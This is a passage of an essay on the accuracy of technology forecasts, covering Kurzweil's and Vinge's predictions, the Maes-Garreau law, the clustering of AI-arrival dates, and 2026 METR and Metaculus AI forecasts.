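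Sometimes the predicted year stays the same while the definition of the event changes. Vinge listed several routes to superhuman intelligence, including links between people and computers so close that the users might count as superhuman. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably already get full marks on any written intelligence test. That route was therefore nearly complete in 1993 if the definition is loose, but it may still be far off in 2030 if the definition is strict.

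Kurzweil's date of 2029 has the same problem. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, quote him as predicting that a computer will pass the Turing test by then, meaning that judges who converse with it in writing can't tell it from a person. He has a $20,000 bet on this with the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor. *Machines of Loving Grace* gives his prediction for the same year as an AI that can "do everything that any human being can do".

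These thresholds can be met years apart. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute text conversations took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it played a human character. By that loose standard, the Turing-test forecast came true four years early. Kapor's bet requires much longer interviews, and no AI yet does everything a person can do. A forecaster who can choose among these definitions afterwards has a good chance of being right in 2029.

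### When the forecast becomes a plan

A date can also last because people organise their work around it. A new generation of chips needs new machines, materials and design software from many companies, and each company needs years to develop its part. A supplier that finishes early has no customers, and one that finishes late delays everyone else. In 1992 the American chip industry began drawing up shared roadmaps to coordinate this work. The roadmaps extended the trend in chip-making about fifteen years ahead and listed what each part of the process would have to achieve by when. Later editions marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet, so researchers could see where the industry needed their help.

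A forecast used this way helps bring about what it predicts, though not always on the predicted date. In the 1994 roadmap, chips with features 0.18 micrometres wide were due in 2001, and chips with 0.13-micrometre features in 2004. Intel was selling the first in 1999 and the second in 2001. Every company knew its rivals had the same schedule, so it had to beat that schedule to gain an advantage.

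Coordination can make a trend more reliable while it lasts, but it also makes the trend's past accuracy harder to interpret. Armstrong and Sotala suggest testing a trend by asking whether it would have survived if history had gone differently. They concluded that Moore's law seemed to depend mainly on a market economy and the absence of major catastrophes. The roadmaps are a reason to add companies' shared confidence in the schedule to that list. That confidence can't be the whole explanation, because chips had been improving exponentially for three decades before the first roadmap.

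Nor could a plan overcome a physical limit, as the 2001 roadmap's forecast of clock speeds showed.

### Just in time for the forecaster

Forecasters may also settle on a date because they hope to live to see it. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about people who expected to escape death by copying their minds into computers. She plotted the year each person expected this to become possible and the year that person would turn 70. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two years matched for everyone.

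Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data. Kevin Kelly, a technology writer, turned her observation into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point*, naming it after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. According to the law, most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's own lifetime. Kelly collected predictions of the Singularity to check the law. Half of the predicted dates fell before the forecaster's death, assuming everyone lives to 100.

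This version of the law is too easy to satisfy. A 45-year-old who expects to live to 80 satisfies it with any date in the next 35 years, even if they didn't consider their own death when choosing it. Maes had noticed a much more specific pattern, in which the dates fell close to the end of each person's life.

Armstrong and Sotala tested that stronger claim on 55 predictions of human-level AI for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Only 12 of the predicted dates, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after, about 17% would have fallen within five years of it by chance, so the excess is small.

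AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* checked a later version of the data differently. If people predicted that human-level AI would arrive around the end of their lives, a 30-year-old would put it about fifty years away and a 70-year-old about ten, so age and predicted waiting time would have a strong negative correlation. The actual correlation was −0.017, which is practically zero.

The law may have survived because the best-known forecasters seem to fit it. Vinge was 78 when the thirty years in his forecast ended in 2023, and he died the following March. Kurzweil will be 81 in 2029 and 97 in 2045. AI Impacts also leaves open the possibility that the law holds for mind uploading, which would save the forecaster's life more directly than human-level AI would, but the only striking evidence for this comes from data that Maes didn't keep.

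In *Postscript Re*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001) objects that Kurzweil sees many separate trends focusing on a moment "we will likely live to see", and asks whether Kurzweil chose the points to fit his curves. As a child in the 1960s, Lanier felt that moral progress was accelerating in the same way. Someone could have plotted American independence, the Civil War, votes for women, civil rights and the anti-war movement, and extended the curve to a singularity in about 1969. This explanation doesn't involve a fear of death, because such a curve, like Kurzweil's chart of milestones, tends to peak in its author's own time however long the author expects to live.

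### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala found a pattern in how far ahead people place human-level AI. They used 257 predictions about AI that researchers at the Singularity Institute had gathered from publications since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI or something close to it.

To compare the predictions, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which a forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median expert's date when a group had answered. If a forecaster gave a date only for a weaker or stronger form of AI, he used that date unchanged. Vinge's range became 2017, a year Vinge never singled out. Some simplification was unavoidable, but it discards the uncertainty that careful forecasters had included.

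Of the 95 dates predicted for human-level AI, 34 were between 16 and 25 years after the prediction. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed without it showed much the same pattern. A popular explanation is that such a date is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but too distant to embarrass them during their career. Armstrong and Sotala call the clustering weak evidence for such a preference.

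This pattern differs from Vinge's. Someone who extends a trend should name roughly the same year each time, but here the predicted year keeps moving later and the wait stays about the same. This suggests that many of the forecasters were not taking their dates from a fixed curve, whatever they may have said about computing power.

A forecast that always stays the same number of years away isn't necessarily a mistake. Suppose that AI depends on a breakthrough that has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any year, regardless of how long people have waited. Every year until the breakthrough comes, the median forecast would then be about twenty years away.

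Armstrong and Sotala distinguish steady work from new insight. People can predict steady work fairly well but can hardly predict insights at all. Moore's law is their extreme example of steady work. Proving the Riemann hypothesis requires insight, so mathematicians seldom say when someone will do it. A forecaster who expects AI as soon as computers match the brain is treating it as steady work, and Armstrong and Sotala complain that such forecasters often fail to show that AI needs no new insight. Forecasters also can't learn from practice, because it takes a long time to find out whether a twenty-year prediction was accurate.

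Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, turned out to be an error. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had probably misread a column in their spreadsheet. They took it to record whether the forecaster was an expert, but it recorded whether the prediction rested on expert authority. As a result, Kurzweil, Brooks and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed with the correction.

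The clustering doesn't depend on that column, because 34 of the 95 predictions fall in the same ten-year band however anyone divides up the forecasters. Armstrong supplied a new comparison using groups based on people's actual fields. ("AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on artificial general intelligence.)

| Forecasters | Dates 10 to 25 years ahead | Dates more than 75 years ahead |
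|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ a great deal, though Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already thought it would succeed soon. The clustering also looks weaker here than in the original study, since the share for all forecasters is again 36% but covers a band of 15 years instead of ten.

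### Two scores for one book

Forecasters get almost no feedback on their predictions of human-level AI, but Kurzweil also made many shorter-term forecasts that people can check. His 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019 and other years. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil counts 147 predictions for 2009. He marks 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partially correct and 3 as wrong, and so claims a success rate of 86%.

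To get an independent assessment, Stuart Armstrong recruited nine volunteers. As he reports in *Assessing Kurzweil*, they rated 172 predictions from the book on a five-point scale from true to false.

| Scorer | Predictions | Correct or mostly correct | Wrong or mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, early 2010 | 108 | 94% | 3% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's volunteers | 172 | 42% | 46% |

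Another group of volunteers, from the website Youtopia, was harsher still, with 30% correct and 57% wrong.

The science journalist John Rennie helps explain the gap in *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* (IEEE Spectrum, 2010), where he argues that many of Kurzweil's predictions are so loosely worded that almost nothing could refute them. In a 2005 talk, for example, Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. The prediction was false if he meant it literally, and if he meant that people would carry smartphones and other small devices instead, many in his audience already did.

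Many of the disputes are about how common a technology has to be for a prediction to count as correct. Kurzweil predicted that three-dimensional chips would be in common use by 2009. In early 2010 he defended this by saying that many if not most of the chips then in production were three-dimensional. By October he had narrowed the claim to most of the chips made for certain kinds of sensor, and still counted the prediction as correct. His October document also cites a forecast that the main type of stacked chip would have 6% of the market by 2015.

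He also predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and defends this by counting music players and cameras as computers. He defends his prediction about displays that project images into the eye by pointing out that he never said they would be common. Each defence is arguable, but he always chooses the reading that makes him right.

Rennie's other main complaint, that Kurzweil's successful predictions were unoriginal, is weaker. He notes that the French were already using an online network called Minitel when Kurzweil predicted a networked society. Kurzweil therefore deserves less credit for imagination, but his forecast was no less accurate.

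In 2010, Kurzweil also used "essentially correct" for predictions that would come true within a few years of 2009, arguing that the book specified decades, not years. Yet in an interview with Fortune (2017), he said that 78% of the predictions were correct "exactly to the year". He had marked the same share as entirely correct in 2010.

The wording explains only part of the gap of 44 percentage points between Kurzweil's score and the volunteers'. If his 12 late predictions are not counted as correct, his score falls to 78%. If every prediction the volunteers could not decide is counted as correct, theirs rises from 42% to 54%. The remaining 24 points must come from statements that both sides found clear enough to judge but judged differently. Words such as "common" probably account for some of these too, since a reader can be sure of what a vague word means. Others may be due to volunteers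 not knowing about every product on sale in 2009.

The scorers also divided the text differently. Kurzweil predicted that in 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, and that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first part false and the second true. That counts as one success out of two, but the passage would count as a failure if it were scored as a single prediction.

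Armstrong concludes that even a 30% success rate is much better than chance and that Kurzweil is an acceptable forecaster who is very bad at assessing himself. The criticism of Kurzweil's self-assessment is well supported. The comparison with chance is harder to establish, because nobody knows what success rate chance would produce on such varied statements, some of which may have been obvious in 1999. A fairer baseline would be another informed person's predictions from the same year.

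Armstrong repeated the exercise for 2019 with 34 volunteers. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers rated 12% of the predictions true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false. Several of the failed predictions concerned virtual reality so convincing that people could mistake a projected image for someone in the room. Such predictions tend to fail together, so it is hard to tell from the percentages how many separate mistakes Kurzweil made.

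None of these scores directly tests his curves. Kurzweil says that his most important predictions are implicit in his graphs of exponential growth, and that the trends have stayed on course. The volunteers were judging what he inferred from cheaper computing about the products people would buy and how they would live. One reader of Armstrong's results thought that Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but done much better on software. That is surprising, since his best data were about hardware, but a curve for the cost of a calculation doesn't show what chips will be made of. He had expected them to be made of carbon nanotubes by 2019.

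### Off the end of the speed curve

The same curve may have produced trend extrapolation's greatest success and its greatest failure. According to the science writer Damien Broderick's *The Spike*, the US Air Force plotted the top speeds of vehicles over time in 1953 and extended the trend. The curve reached orbital speed within about four years, which seemed preposterous. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957.

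G. Harry Stine, a rocket engineer and science-fiction writer, extended the speed curve further in the 1961 article "Science Fiction Is Too Conservative", published in the magazine *Analog*. The curve was already so steep that its extension became vertical in 1982, implying that vehicles carrying people would reach almost infinite speed that year. Yuri Gagarin had orbited the Earth at about 27,000 kilometres per hour in the spring of 1961. The crew of Apollo 10 reached nearly 40,000 in 1969, about 1/27,000 of the speed of light, and no crew has gone much faster since.

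The 1953 extrapolation worked because rocket engines already existed and two governments were willing to pay for bigger ones. Stine's extrapolation required vehicles to exceed the speed of light, which physicists had considered impossible for half a century. He could not have found this limit from past speeds, because it was still tens of thousands of times higher than any of them.

Lanier describes a forecast that failed even though the trend behind it continued. In the 1960s *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 machines would be so productive that no American would need to work for a living, and that everyone would receive a payment in the post worth $30,000 to $40,000 in 1966 dollars. Productivity kept rising exponentially, but people went on working. Lanier suggests several reasons, including growing inequality and a work ethic entrenched by law and habit. Better measurements of productivity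 would not have revealed that the forecast was wrong about the threshold at which people would no longer need to work.

Single cases like these can't show whether extrapolation is more accurate than other methods. In *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues checked published forecasts against what had happened and tested whether nine attributes affected accuracy. Only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative methods, which include trend extrapolation, were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones.

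Forecasts based on expert judgement, however, were the most likely to describe something that happened. Fye and colleagues conclude that experts are better at predicting whether an event will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. The speed curve is consistent with this, since extrapolating it gave a good date for reaching orbit, but a physicist was needed to rule out infinite speed. The comparison of methods wasn't a controlled experiment, though. Forecasters extrapolate where good measurements exist, and technologies with good measurements may be easier to predict by any method.

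### Forecasts that were too cautious

Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts were about as likely to put an event too late as too early. Kurzweil's best-known success is a mild example of a date set too late. In the 1980s he predicted that a computer would defeat the world chess champion by 1998, and IBM's Deep Blue did so in 1997. Chess players have numerical ratings, and beating the champion is an unmistakable event, so this prediction didn't lead to the disputes over wording that surround his others.

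A faster reversal came in AI forecasting in 2026. The METR staff member who made the 24-hour forecast on 14 January had put her 20th percentile at about 15 hours and her 80th at about 40. A month later, after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, she decided that her forecast was much too conservative and raised her guess to over 100 hours. As evidence, her essay *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) reports that the model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours.

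That correction may have gone too far. The indirect estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the strongest models of November 2026 is within her original range. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 contained that whole range, so this one result was a fairly weak reason to abandon it. Her forecast is much easier to assess because she published percentiles instead of a single date. Readers can see from them that 40 hours would be high but not astonishing.

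In the same set of predictions, she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year. She had begun to doubt this estimate after other forecasters told her it was rather high, but because of the new model she came to think 10% was about right. She wrote that for the first time she could see no solid trend that would rule out full automation by then.

Between August 2025 and July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their median date for the first "weakly general" AI later, to 23 August 2028, with about 1,800 people taking part. In those months, the time horizons METR measured rose from about 3 hours to at least 16.

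The question's definition may explain part of this. It requires one system to pass several tests, including an old Atari game and a Turing test like the one used for the Loebner Prize, an annual contest that no longer takes place. The question can't resolve until someone runs all of these tests, and AI companies have little reason to do so. The median can therefore move later even while AI improves quickly, because it partly reflects when forecasters expect someone to run the tests.
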